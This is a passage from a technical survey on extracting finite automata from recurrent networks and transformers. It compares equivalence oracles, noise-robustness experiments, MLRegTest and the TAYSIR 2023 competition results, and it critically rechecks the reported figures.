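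PAC sampling also accepted an automaton after two counterexamples. It used ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, with uniformly random symbols and lengths spread evenly between 4 and 20. Random-W averaged about 166 tests for each further counterexample.

This is consistent with the PAC guarantee. Under the distribution that Muškardin used, only about one word in 170,000 is balanced and has three or more levels of nesting. An automaton that handles two levels would therefore be well within the tolerance of one in 1,000 if the network were otherwise correct. The schedule calls for 6,685 words in the third round, which such an automaton would pass about 96% of the time. Random-W finds the disagreement quickly because it can start with nested brackets that the hypothesis already handles and then add another pair.

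A fourth oracle makes more specific use of the hypothesis, choosing each symbol by whether it changes the hypothesis's state. The user sets the probability of choosing one that does. Letters never change the state of a bracket automaton, so this probability controls how many brackets the test words contain. In uniformly random words, only 7% of the symbols are brackets. This oracle needed one test to refute the automaton that PAC sampling had accepted, and at most 14 tests to find each of the next five counterexamples. On the automaton that the white-box oracle had accepted, it took at most 0.03 seconds per counterexample. It suits this language well, and Muškardin presents it as a way of using prior knowledge.

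#### One network, round by round

For a network trained on grammar 3, Muškardin recorded how many tests each oracle needed in every round:

| Round | Hypothesis size, PAC sampling | Tests to refute it | Hypothesis size, random-W | Tests to refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
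| 6 | 46 | accepted | 257 | 12 |

The five-state automaton in round 3 is the intended one, so any counterexample to it is an error of the network. Finding the first such error took far longer than finding the earlier counterexamples. After that, random-W needed very few tests, and by round 10 its hypothesis had 431 states. Muškardin attributes this to the states that the first error adds to the hypothesis. These states let the oracle return to the part of the network's behaviour where the error occurred, and further errors are often close by. PAC sampling does not use these states and generates each word independently.

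The PAC sampler in this run must have been allowed to draw more words than ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 permit, since round 3 would have ended after 6,685 words under those settings. The sampler would then almost certainly have accepted the five-state automaton. That would have been correct under its sampling distribution, because if the disagreement rate had been above one in 1,000, the chance of drawing more than 33,000 words without a disagreement would have been negligible.

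### A simpler way to split regions

Training an SVM for every split takes time. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replace it with a flat boundary halfway between the two conflicting vectors h₁ and h₂. A vector h falls on one side or the other according to the sign of

(h₂ − h₁) · (h − (h₁ + h₂)/2),

which amounts to asking whether h is closer to h₁ or to h₂. No training is necessary.

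Their search also differs from the original. It goes through the possible words in order and compares the answers of the hypothesis, the partition and the network. It stops after ten seconds, after more than ten splits without a counterexample, or when the words are more than five symbols longer than the last counterexample.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained one LSTM and one GRU, each with a single layer of 16 units, on each of 27 regular languages, including the Tomita grammars. They compared each extracted automaton with its network on every word up to the maximum training length, which was 15 symbols for two-letter alphabets and 10 for three-letter alphabets. To the precision reported, agreement was 100% for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. One of the two remaining LSTMs was trained on words whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. The smallest automaton for this language has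 32 states, and the extraction stopped at 28 states with 68% agreement. The other LSTM's automaton had 94% agreement but an F-measure of only 0.19.

Some automata were faithful to networks that had learned the wrong language. The LSTM for grammar 5 should have accepted only words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. It accepted all of these, but also an equal number of words outside the language, and its accuracy was 83%. A network that accepts every word of even length would have the same scores. The extracted automaton agreed with the LSTM on almost every word, so it reproduced the mistake accurately.

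Wickramasinghe and colleagues compared the two ways of splitting regions by putting SVMs into their own program and leaving everything else unchanged. The version with flat boundaries was significantly faster for LSTMs (p = 0.004) and GRUs (p = 0.046), though only narrowly significant for GRUs. Many runs of both versions reached the ten-second limit, so the total times are a rough measure. They report only times for the SVM version, so the experiment does not show which version finds more counterexamples. Starting with k-means clusters instead of a single region reduced the number of splits but saved no time overall.

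Wickramasinghe and colleagues conclude that if a network scores 100% in training and testing, the extracted automaton represents its training language exactly. Their evidence covers only words within the training lengths, so a network that fails on words of 20 or more symbols would have passed the whole evaluation. The errors that random-W found in networks with perfect scores are also evidence against the conclusion as a general rule, although those networks were larger.

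They did not compare their method with random sampling or conformance testing, so it is unclear whether the method would have avoided the early acceptances that Muškardin observed with the original white-box oracle.

White-box oracles of this kind also rely on a fixed-size state vector that the network updates with each symbol. A transformer instead refers back to all earlier symbols, so its memory grows with the word, and the method cannot be applied directly. Black-box oracles don't have this problem, so Muškardin could use the same procedure for transformers in a 2023 competition, and da Silva and Yovine could apply PAC sampling to them.

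### Time limits and stopping rules

The oracles did not have equal chances in these experiments, even with the same time limit. In 2018, both had 400 seconds, but the random sampler had to work through the short words first. In the later bracket experiment, the white-box oracle stopped because it found no more conflicts, so extra time would not have helped. With a stricter tolerance, PAC sampling would have searched for longer. A randomised suite can run indefinitely, so the user decides how many tests to run.

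A fairer comparison would give each oracle the same network and hypothesis and count how many times it runs the network before finding a counterexample. Round 3 for grammar 3 comes close, with PAC sampling using 33,929 tests and random-W using 1,428. However, the number of tests before the first success varies widely by chance. Even if both kinds of test were equally likely to find a counterexample, PAC sampling would need at least 24 times as many tests as random-W in about 4% of such comparisons. Muškardin repeated the experiments but reports only one representative run of each and does not report how much the results varied. The counts also leave out the length of the test words, which affects how long each test takes.

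Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network and the automaton on it, no matter how long the search took or whether another oracle had a smaller budget. An oracle's acceptance of an automaton is much weaker evidence, even when several oracles agree. All three oracles stopped at four states for grammar 4, the number the language needs. If that network made errors only on words of more than 20 symbols, its rate of disagreement with the automaton would be zero under the PAC sampler's distribution. The white-box oracle could also miss the errors if its regions did not separate the vectors involved, and random-W would have to generate a long enough word to find them.

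## Experiments that change the noise or the sampling distribution

The comparisons of oracles could not show how much of the disagreement each oracle had missed, because nobody knows in advance how often a trained network errs or on which words. In other experiments, researchers either set the disagreement themselves, by altering the answers of a known automaton, or change the kind of words on which they test a network.

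### A distribution with one parameter

Ye and colleagues draw words from a distribution with a single parameter μ between 0 and 1. Starting from the empty word, the sampler stops with probability μ and otherwise adds a uniformly chosen letter, then repeats the choice. Over an alphabet of s letters, a particular word w of n symbols has the probability

Pr(w) = μ · ((1 − μ)/s)^n.

The mean word length is 1/μ − 1. With μ = 0.01, the value in most of their experiments, words have 99 symbols on average. The fair coin tosses in earlier examples correspond to μ = ½ and a mean length of one symbol.

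A share (1 − μ)^ℓ of all words has at least ℓ symbols. This determines how visible a fault is if it appears only in long words, as in the network that recognises an even number of a's up to 19 symbols and rejects everything longer. Its disagreement rate with the two-state automaton is (1 − μ)^20 / 2:

| μ | Mean length | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.00005% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 40.9% |
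| 0.001 | 999 | 49.0% |

With μ = 0.1, the average word is less than half as long as the shortest word that reveals the fault, but a sample of 1,199 words would still contain about 73 disagreements. With the same μ, a sample of that size would almost certainly miss a fault that appeared only in words of at least 200 symbols, because fewer than one word in a billion is that long.

### Learning an automaton back from a noisy copy

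Ye and colleagues generated random automata with 20 to 60 states, altered their answers, and ran a PAC version of L\* on the altered device. They then checked whether learning had removed the alterations. If A is the original automaton, M the noisy device and H the learned automaton, they calculate

gain = d(A, M) / d(A, H),

where d is the disagreement rate under the distribution above. A gain above 1 means that H is closer to the original than the noisy device is. The gain is about accuracy, because A takes the place of the intended language. The fidelity of H is 1 − d(M, H).

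In the simplest experiment, the device gives the wrong answer to each word with probability p. It decides this separately for every word and then keeps to its answer, so asking again does not help. The results are averages over 50 automata:

| Flip rate p | Learned automaton's distance from the original | Its distance from the noisy device | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | 13.3% | 0.07 |
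| 0.005 | 4.4% | 4.8% | 0.11 |
| 0.0025 | 0.33% | 0.57% | 0.75 |
| 0.0015 | 0.027% | 0.17% | 5.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.006% | 0.10% | 15.8 |

Ye and colleagues put the threshold at a flip rate of around 0.0025. Below it, the learner recovers the original almost exactly, and its remaining disagreement with the device is due to the noise. Above it, learning makes matters worse by both measures. At a flip rate of 1%, the original automaton agrees with the device on 99% of words, but the learned automaton agrees with it on only 86.7%.

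A plausible reason is that L\* treats every answer as correct. It adds states to account for wrong answers, and these states affect many other words. The sampling check doesn't stop this in time, because it can also reject a hypothesis that is within the tolerance. For example, if the learner has exactly recovered a 40-state original by round 40, the check in that round takes 6,605 words with ε = δ = 0.005. At a flip rate of 0.001, the chance that the device answers all of them correctly is about 0.1%.

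By the 250-round limit, the learner has usually added states it does not need. To reduce this surplus, Ye and colleagues saved the hypothesis every ten rounds and returned the smallest saved automaton that was very close to the last one. At a flip rate of 0.001, this cut the average size from 67 to 45 states without reducing the gain. At 0.01, the average stayed at about 183 states.

### Random and systematic deviations

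A second kind of noise affects letters instead of answers. The device changes each letter with a small probability, then classifies the altered word correctly. The results resemble those for flipped answers. The gain was about 4 when the device differed from the original on 0.1% to 0.2% of words, and 0.3 when it differed on 0.2% to 0.5%.

The third kind of noise is systematic. Each letter has a fixed whole-number value, and the device adds these values to a fixed starting number as it reads a word. It accepts every word that the original accepts, plus every word whose total is zero or less. For example, if a counts +1, b counts −1 and the starting number is 0, the device also accepts all words with at least as many b's as a's. In general, no finite automaton can recognise all the words that satisfy this rule, because the total has no limit.

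With this noise, the gain was below 1 at every level, ranging from 0.48 to 0.72 even when the device differed from the original on fewer than one word in 2,000. At each level, the learned automaton was on average closer to the device than to the original. Ye and colleagues count this as a failure because they want to recover the original, but it is partly a success for someone who wants to describe the device. Among devices that differed from the original on 0.1% to 0.2% of words, the learned automaton disagreed with the device on 0.121% of words on average, while the original disagreed with it on 0.143%. Among devices that differed on 0.5% to 2.5% of words, the learned automaton was less faithful than the original, disagreeing with the device on 2.1% of words compared with 1.2%.

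Ye and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the noise. They prove that randomly flipping answers almost surely produces a language that no computer program can enumerate. For any fixed language, the probability that the device agrees with it on the first n words is at most (1 − p)^n when p is below ½, which tends to zero as n grows. There are only countably many programs, so the probability that the device matches the language of any program is also zero. The learner therefore has no rule to find in the random noise, whereas the counter follows a simple one.

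When the noise alters letters, the same result requires a condition on the original automaton. Two words of equal length must lead to an accepting and a rejecting state, each in a part of the automaton that no further input can leave. An automaton that accepts exactly the words of odd length fails this condition, and replacing letters never changes whether it accepts a word. When the noise affected 0.05% to 0.1% of words, Ye and colleagues found an average gain of 11.1 for automata that satisfy the condition and 1.2 for those that do not.

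This supports their explanation, but lack of structure is not enough for learning to succeed. The theorem about flipped answers applies equally at rates of 0.1% and 1%, yet the learner did very badly at 1%.

In another experiment, the noise affected only words that begin with aaa, which made up less than 0.8% of the distribution. The original rejects all of these words, while the device accepts each with probability ½. Ye and colleagues report that the learned automaton was closer to the original than to a version that accepts all these words, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3. However, their published distances can't all be right. The original and the accepting version disagree on every word that begins with aaa, so the learned automaton must disagree with one of them on each such word. Its distances to the two must therefore add up to at least the distance between them. In all five groups,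 they add up to less. In one group, for example, they are 0.29% and 0.38%, which add up to 0.67%, but the distance between the original and the accepting version is 0.80%.

All these devices are artificial, and Ye and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. The errors that other researchers found in networks, such as accepting email addresses without an @, look more like systematic deviations than random flips. If that is typical, L\* will tend to learn a network's errors along with its intended language. Fidelity requires this, but it also makes extraction an unreliable way to clean up a faulty network.

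### Changing the average word length

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with flipped answers for five values of μ. Each entry is an average gain over 22 automata, leaving out the best and worst results:

| Flip rate | μ = 0.001 (mean length 999) | μ = 0.005 (199) | μ = 0.01 (99) | μ = 0.05 (19) | μ = 0.1 (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
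| 0.0025 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| 0.0015 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 2.27 | 2.07 | 1.65 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

They see a peak at about μ = 0.01 in the rows where the gain exceeds 1. They suggest this is because short words do not distinguish well between languages, while long words lead the learner to fit the noise.

The position of the peak is unclear. It lies at 0.005 for a flip rate of 0.001, and at 0.05 for a flip rate of 0.0025. The difference between 10.9 and 8.9 probably means little, because the averages vary a great deal from one set of automata to another. For example, experiments that all used a flip rate of 0.001, μ = 0.01 and ε = δ = 0.005 produced average gains of 3.6, 6.5, 8.9 and 15.8. The drop to 1.8 for very long words is larger than the difference near the peak, but it too comes from a single set of 22 automata.

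The table shows that the noise threshold depends on the sampling distribution. At a flip rate of 0.0025, learning removes noise when words average 19 symbols but adds errors when they average 99.

In each column, the same μ determines both the words that the learner sees and the words that count towards the distance. The table therefore can't show how an automaton learned from words of about 9 symbols would perform on words of about 999. Testing that would require learning with one value of μ and measuring the distance with another.

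### Asking only about well-formed inputs

A tester can also change the distribution by excluding some words. In work in progress from November 2026, Da Silva and Yovine show what this can hide. Their targets are languages with nested brackets, which are generally not regular, so they learn automata that read trees instead of words.

In a proper tree, each opening bracket has two branches. One contains what is inside the brackets, and the other contains the matching closing bracket followed by the rest of the word. The learner also builds misshapen trees, in which the closing bracket is missing or in the wrong place. Reading the symbols of such a tree in order still gives a word, which may or may not be balanced.

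An earlier method, which Da Silva and Yovine call a gated learner, runs the network only on proper trees and records a "no" for every other tree. Their own version also runs the network on misshapen trees that spell unbalanced words and records its output. It keeps the automatic "no" for misshapen trees that spell balanced words, because the network's output for such a word is already recorded with the word's proper tree.

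To see what the gate hides, they also ran the network on the unbalanced words that came up in the gated learner's run, without passing on the answers. They call each such test a probe. On 15 languages that contain only balanced words, the targets rejected all 24,228 probes, as they should. Three other targets accepted some or all of them:

| Target | Learner | Probes | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
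| Accepts every word | gated | 684 | 684 | 100% |
| Accepts every word | ungated | 33,478 | 33,478 | 100% |
| Accepts balanced words, also with one extra closing bracket in front | gated | 708 | 134 | 19% |
| Accepts balanced words, also with one extra closing bracket in front | ungated | 8,576 | 1,777 | 21% |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | gated | 78 | 33 | 42% |
| Transformer trained on balanced brackets | ungated | 12,001 | 9,535 | 79% |

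The gated learner extracted a two-rule grammar from the transformer. The grammar generates exactly the intended language, balanced brackets, and agreed with the network on the balanced words in the comparison. However, the network also accepted thousands of words that the grammar rejects. The ungated learner recorded 9,535 of these, of which 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones.

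The gated learner's sampling check could not reveal this, because the gate replaces the network's answer in the check as well. On the 15 control languages, 79% of all membership queries were about unbalanced words. If the target had been a network, the gated learner would have answered these queries without running it. A PAC guarantee for the gated learner therefore bounds the disagreement between the extracted automaton and a version of the network that rejects every unbalanced word.

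Each learner's progress determined its probes, so the shares in the table are not PAC estimates of how often the transformer accepts unbalanced words. Once the network had accepted some unbalanced words from the ungated learner, that learner added states to describe them and queried related words. As a result, the same network accepted 42% of one learner's probes and 79% of the other's. The counts may also include some words more than once, because several misshapen trees can spell the same word.

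The target with the extra closing bracket accepts 23 of the 1,000 unbalanced words of up to nine brackets, a true rate of 2.3%. The shares recorded for both learners were about eight to nine times as high.

### Words close to the boundary

A different choice of test words can also lower a score, even when the words are neither longer nor malformed. To measure this effect, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) built *MLRegTest*, a benchmark based on 1,800 regular languages. They trained 21,600 networks on words of 20 to 29 symbols, using four architectures and three sizes of training set. They then tested each network on four sets of words, each set half in the language and half outside it.

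Two of the sets contain random words. The other two consist of pairs that differ by a single edit, meaning one inserted, deleted or replaced symbol, where one word belongs to the language and the other doesn't. Van der Poel and colleagues call these sets adversarial, although they use only the language to construct them and not the network's answers. The average accuracy was:

| Word length | Random words | Adversarial pairs |
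|---|---|---|
| 20–29 symbols | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| 31–50 symbols | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Moving to adversarial pairs lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points, roughly three times as much as moving to longer words. For the shorter words, the error rate rose from 5.6% to 21.9%. Accuracy fell least for GRUs, from 97.6% to 84.5%, while for simple RNNs it fell from 94.8% to 71.4%.

The earlier example, the language of words over {a, b, c, d} that begin with abc, helps explain the gap. Suppose a network accepts every word that begins with ab. It classifies 97.6% of a balanced set of long random words correctly, because few of the words outside the language begin with ab. In an adversarial pair, the word outside the language differs from the word inside it by a small edit. If the edit replaces one of the first three letters, each equally likely, a third of the edited words still begin with ab. The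 network wrongly accepts these, and its accuracy falls to 83%.

Van der Poel and colleagues first generated words for the random sets by choosing uniformly among an automaton's possible transitions at each step. For the language of words that contain aa, over an alphabet of 64 letters, this rarely produced aa by chance. Because the automaton could produce only words in the language, it usually forced aa into the last two positions, so a network could have scored well from the end of the word alone. The researchers therefore weighted the transitions so that all words of the same length in the language were equally likely.

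The benchmark compares networks with languages and involves no extraction, but a network's accuracy is also the fidelity of the correct automaton to that network, because the correct automaton gives the right answer on every test word. If L\* returned the correct automaton for a network with average scores, the automaton's fidelity would be 94.4% on short random words and 78.1% on the pairs. The two figures are equally correct. The pairs give more weight to words a network is likely to get wrong, and they don't estimate how often it would err in ordinary use.

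### Words longer than those in the test

Recent experiments on input length also compare networks with their tasks, and they show that agreement on short inputs can be weak evidence of agreement on long ones. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), two transformers learned to track sequences of swaps. One applied the same layer repeatedly, once per input step, and the other had seven separate layers. Both answered every test sequence of the training lengths correctly. On sequences of 11 to 19 swaps, the repeated-layer network answered 90.6% completely correctly, compared with 28.1% for the seven-layer network. At 40 to 80 swaps, the repeated-layer network no longer had an advantage.

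*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports tests at every length from 41 to 500 symbols, with 32 random inputs per length. Transformers fitted their training lengths on six tasks, including one that requires tracking a position on a cycle, but did not extrapolate to longer inputs on any of them. The paper also proves that a network can fit the training inputs and fail on longer ones if its answers depend on a quantity that changes with length, such as a symbol's position or a slowly drifting recurrent state.

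A recurrent network can avoid this kind of failure if its state vectors merge. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies RNNs that learn whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of 1s, and finds that they come to represent different histories with the same state. Reading another symbol can then lead back to an earlier state, as in a finite automaton, so the same few states are enough for sequences of any length. According to the paper, this account applies less clearly to transformers, which lack this recurrent state.

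*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* examines a transformer trained on sequences of 10 to 20 symbols. Just outside this range, the neurons that track the automaton's states became less precise in the last few steps, but the loss of precision disappeared at greater lengths. The paper concludes that the model's ability to activate the right neurons may not limit its performance on longer sequences.

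For one class of transformers, agreement on all words up to a certain length guarantees agreement on all longer words. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) consider transformers that compute with finite precision and have no information about symbol positions. Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. The same is true of two such transformers run side by side, so the pair can change state at most some number C of times, and if the two agree on all words of up to C symbols, they agree on every word.

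There is also a version for random samples. With an alphabet of s letters, let K be at least

s · (C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C ln(1/ε))).

If two transformers disagree on at most a share ε of all words of up to K symbols, they disagree on less than 3ε of all words up to any greater length. As long as a move remains, each random letter has at least a 1/s chance of causing the next one, so most words of K symbols have already reached the point where nothing changes. If C were 100, for example, a two-letter alphabet and ε = 0.005 would require words of up to 277 symbols. Agreement on 99.5% of these words would imply agreement on more than 98.5% of all words up to any greater length.

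The limit C resembles the assumption about extra states in conformance testing, but the tester does not have to guess it because it follows from the size and precision of the transformers. But the known bounds on C are too large to use for realistic models, and the theorem gives no assurance for words shorter than C.

The result also compares two transformers of this class, not a transformer and an arbitrary automaton. The two-state automaton for an even number of a's returns to its Even state after every second a, and no transformer of this class can imitate that. If L\* proposed that automaton for such a transformer, the two would disagree on some word, even if they agreed on every word in the test.

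## Extraction from networks whose correct automaton is unknown

Nobody has a correct automaton for proteins, English text or handwritten digits, so an automaton extracted from a network trained on such data can't be checked against the intended language. The evidence for the automaton is instead its agreement with the network on a chosen set of words.

### The TAYSIR competition

In the TAYSIR competition, held in spring 2023, participants had to replace 21 trained networks with simpler models. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (*TAYSIR Competition*, 2023) picked 11 classifiers and 10 language models from more than 10,000 networks. They left out data sets on which no network did well enough, and networks that their own baseline method already reproduced. More than 40 teams registered, and seven of them submitted over 700 models.

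The organisers gave participants each network and the validation words used during its training. They compared each submission's answers with the network's on hidden test words, so the score measured fidelity even where the network was wrong.

The classifiers learned from three kinds of data, which the participants did not know:

- Tasks 1 to 7 used regular languages from MLRegTest, the benchmark by van der Poel and colleagues.
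- Tasks 9 and 10 used artificial context-free grammars, the type of grammar that describes nested brackets. Finite automata can't match such languages in general.
- Tasks 8 and 11 used protein sequences, and the networks had to recognise enzymes.

The hidden sets presumably contained 100,000 words for the regular languages, 2,411 for the context-free languages and 4,774 for the proteins. Eyraud and colleagues do not state these sizes, but the published error rates are whole multiples of 1/100,000, 1/2,411 and 1/4,774 respectively.

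The score, which participants tried to make as low as possible, combined error with simplicity:

score = ½ · disagreement rate + ¼ · memory ratio + ¼ · time ratio.

The ratios compare the submitted model's memory and computing time with the network's. Memory was a poor measure of an automaton's size, because even a program that always answered "true" took about 120 megabytes. The winning team's 7,708-state automaton for task 1 used 122 mebibytes, and its two-state automaton for task 7 used 120. Differences between software libraries mattered more than the automaton's size. On task 3, the top two entries both agreed with the network on every test word, but their scores differed by the equivalent of 3.7 percentage points of disagreement.

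The overall winners were Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, who combined automata learning with tests built from the hypothesis. The runners-up were Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, who used L\* with PAC sampling. These are their results for the classifiers:

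| Task | Network | Network's accuracy | Winners' disagreement with the network | Winners' states | Runners-up's disagreement | Runners-up's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, regular | Simple RNN | 99.8% | 7.50% | 7,708 | 8.44% | 38,400 |
| 2, regular | Simple RNN | 99.8% | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 3, regular | GRU | 100% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 4, regular | GRU | 99.9% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5, regular | GRU | 100% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
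| 6, regular | LSTM | 99.7% | 0.002% | 18 | 0.001% | 2 |
| 7, regular | Transformer | 100% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8, proteins | GRU | 73.0% | 32.68% | not given | 32.70% | 1 |
| 9, context-free | Simple RNN | 63.9% | 0.75% | about 200 | 3.07% | 33,700 |
| 10, context-free | GRU | 64.7% | 1.49% | about 1,500 | 5.23% | 18,300 |
| 11, proteins | LSTM | 59.8% | 0.84% | about 500 | 2.20% | 16,000 |

The disagreement rates come from the official results. The winners' own report gives several of the same numbers with a per cent sign although they are fractions, which makes those rates look a hundred times lower than they were.

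#### Nearly perfect scores

On task 6, the winners' 18-state automaton classified two of the 100,000 hidden words differently from the network, and the runners-up's two-state automaton classified one differently, so the two automata differ from each other on at most three of these words. Their different sizes mean that they represent different languages, because the learning algorithms return the smallest automaton for a language. When Muškardin and colleagues tested the 18-state automaton more thoroughly, they found many counterexamples, and the hypothesis automaton grew substantially. They suspect that the network had learned a regular language but did not generalise correctly to all words.

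Similarly, the eight-state automaton for task 2 made no errors on the hidden words, so its disagreement rate on words of that kind is below 0.003% with 95% confidence. But with a stronger equivalence oracle, the same team extracted an automaton with ten states. This fits the results for the Tomita grammars, where tests built from the hypothesis exposed errors in six of seven networks with perfect scores.

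Mayr and colleagues also had a PAC guarantee for tasks 2 to 7, with ε = δ = 0.01. The guarantee covers only words of 22 symbols, because they sampled no other length. For task 6, their learner ran 129 membership queries and proposed the two-state automaton, which passed the first sampling check. Under Angluin's schedule, that check uses 530 words.

#### Perfect agreement on words used for learning

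On task 1, the winners' 7,708-state automaton agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation words but disagreed on 7.5% of the hidden ones. Complete agreement on a fresh sample of that size would have put the disagreement rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but Muškardin and colleagues had already used the validation words as extra tests in their equivalence queries.

The hidden words seem to have been at most slightly harder than the validation words, since the runners-up's automaton had a disagreement rate of 7.1% on the validation words and 8.4% on the hidden ones. Mayr and colleagues generated their own words for learning and used nothing from the validation set except possibly its distribution of word lengths.

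The hidden words were not a fully independent test either, because teams could submit up to 20 models a day and both reports compare several models by their hidden-set error. If a team chose the best of 100 automata on 2,411 words, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 4.0 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 2.5 for a single automaton. The effect is much smaller with 100,000 words.

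### Networks that no small automaton fits

On tasks 1 and 8 to 11, learning did not reach a final automaton. Muškardin and colleagues therefore used KV, an algorithm by Kearns and Vazirani (1994) that uses the same two kinds of query as L\*. KV adds one state per round, so limiting the number of rounds also limits the size of the automaton. They set the limit at 200 rounds for task 9, 1,500 for task 10 and 500 for task 11.

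For task 1, an automaton with 200 states disagreed with the network on about 12% of the hidden words, and one with 7,708 states disagreed on 7.5%. Using 38 times as many states therefore removed little more than a third of the disagreement. The researchers took this as a sign that the network may behave like a context-free language.

Mayr and colleagues limited the running time instead. Every three hours, their learner paused to build an automaton from its unfinished table. The best results came after 15 to 21 hours. For task 11, the learner made 4.8 million membership queries without reaching its first equivalence query, so the submitted automaton had never been checked by sampling.

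For tasks 9 to 11, the runners-up extracted automata that were 12 to 170 times as large as the winners' but less faithful. In an earlier comparison of oracles, Muškardin treated the largest automaton as the most accurate, but these results show that this assumption doesn't hold when comparing automata from different learners.

#### Comparison with a constant answer

The disagreement rates for tasks 8 to 11 are hard to judge without knowing how often the network accepts. On task 9, the organisers' baseline disagreed with the network on 92.7% of the words and another team's model on 7.3%. The unrounded figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model accepted every word and the other rejected every word. If so, a model that always gives the same answer can achieve a disagreement rate of 7.3%. The winners' automaton had a rate of 0.75%, about a tenth of that, while the runners-up's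 model, despite its 33,700 states, had a rate somewhat less than half of it.

By the same reasoning, a constant answer would disagree on 6.8% of the words in task 10, where the runners-up's automaton, with 18,300 states, disagreed on 5.2%. In task 11, a constant answer would disagree on 29.0% of the words, while the winners' automaton disagreed on only 0.84%.

No one extracted an accurate model for Task 8. Mayr and colleagues tried all their methods and found that longer learning produced larger automata with more errors. They eventually submitted a model that rejects every word. It misclassified 1,561 of the 4,774 hidden words, one more than the winners' best model.

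The networks for tasks 8 and 11 learned from the same protein data. The task 8 network, from which it was hard to extract an automaton, recognised enzymes with 73.0% accuracy. The task 11 network, which a 500-state automaton described well, reached only 59.8%. Perhaps the weaker network was easier to describe because it had learned less, although two networks are not enough to tell. The task 11 automaton is faithful to its network, but it identifies enzymes poorly.

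#### Two test sets, two answers

Mayr and colleagues report the disagreement rate of each automaton on both the validation words and the hidden words:

| Task | Validation words | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| 8, proteins | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| 9, context-free | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 10, context-free | 18.2% | 5.2% |
| 11, proteins | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The differences for the proteins are small and could be due to chance, but those for the context-free grammars are too large for that. Tasks 9 and 10 used the same source of data, and the organisers supplied both sets of words, but the disagreement rate more than doubled from one set to the other on task 9 and fell by more than two thirds on task 10. The two sets must differ in some way that affects this rate. Their sizes also suggest a difference, since the organisers usually made the test set twice as large as the validation set, but here it was less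 than half as large.

Anyone can now download the networks, data sets and evaluation scripts from TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN* page and use them to measure the same automata on words from another source.

### Language models scored by whole-word probability

The competition's other ten networks were language models, and participants had to reproduce the probability that each network assigns to a complete word. The organisers scored entries by the mean squared difference between the network's probabilities and the participant's, multiplied by a constant that both teams give as one million.

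Muškardin and colleagues turned this into a problem for ordinary automata learning:

1. Run the network on the validation words and sort its outputs.
2. Divide the sorted list into intervals that each contain the same number of outputs.
3. Replace every output of the network by the nearest interval mean.
4. Learn an automaton that has one of these means as the output of each state.

They used between 10 and 200 intervals. More intervals would have allowed more precise outputs, but also made learning more expensive. Mayr and colleagues learned probabilistic automata with next-symbol probabilities. Five of the tasks used data from outside formal language theory, with these errors after multiplication by a million:

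| Task | Network | Winners' error | Winners' states | Runners-up's error | Runners-up's states | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, natural language | LSTM | 0.0000001 | 123 | 0.0000001 | 8 | 0.498 |
| 10, natural language | Transformer | 0.144 | 1,412 | 0.183 | 218 | 0.200 |
| 7, biological | Simple RNN | 0 | 170 | 0 | 5 | 0.144 |
| 9, biological | GRU | 0 | 55 | 0 | 39 | 0.157 |
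| 8, software | Simple RNN | 0.012 | 162 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.254 |

Eyraud and colleagues write that the winning team won every task in this track, but in the results they report, the runners-up are ahead on task 8.

These errors are weak evidence of fidelity. Long words have probabilities close to zero, so an automaton that returned zero for all of them would have almost no error. For task 7, automata with 5 and 170 states both had an error of zero to seven decimal places. Neither team nor the organisers report the score of a model that always returns zero, so the automata may have been no better than such a model.

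A few likely words can also dominate the average. An automaton that is wrong by 0.1 on one word out of 10,000 and exactly right on the rest has an error of 1 on the competition's scale. An automaton that is wrong by 0.0001 on every word has an error of only 0.01, even though the true probabilities may be far smaller than 0.0001.

This may explain why the errors of the runners-up on the validation words were so weakly related to their errors on the hidden words. On task 2, the error was 6,170 on the validation words and 0.0086 on the hidden ones. On task 10, the natural-language transformer, it was 0.000000017 on the validation words and 0.183 on the hidden ones. Mayr and colleagues also ran PAC checks with ε = δ = 0.01 on these automata, and none passed.

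For that transformer, even the winners' 1,412-state automaton reduced the error by only 28% compared with the baseline. The data had just 33 symbols, whereas large language models use vocabularies of tens of thousands. In his thesis, Muškardin concludes that the method cannot yet handle the high-dimensional data on which people usually train RNNs.

### Newer extractions from transformers and language models

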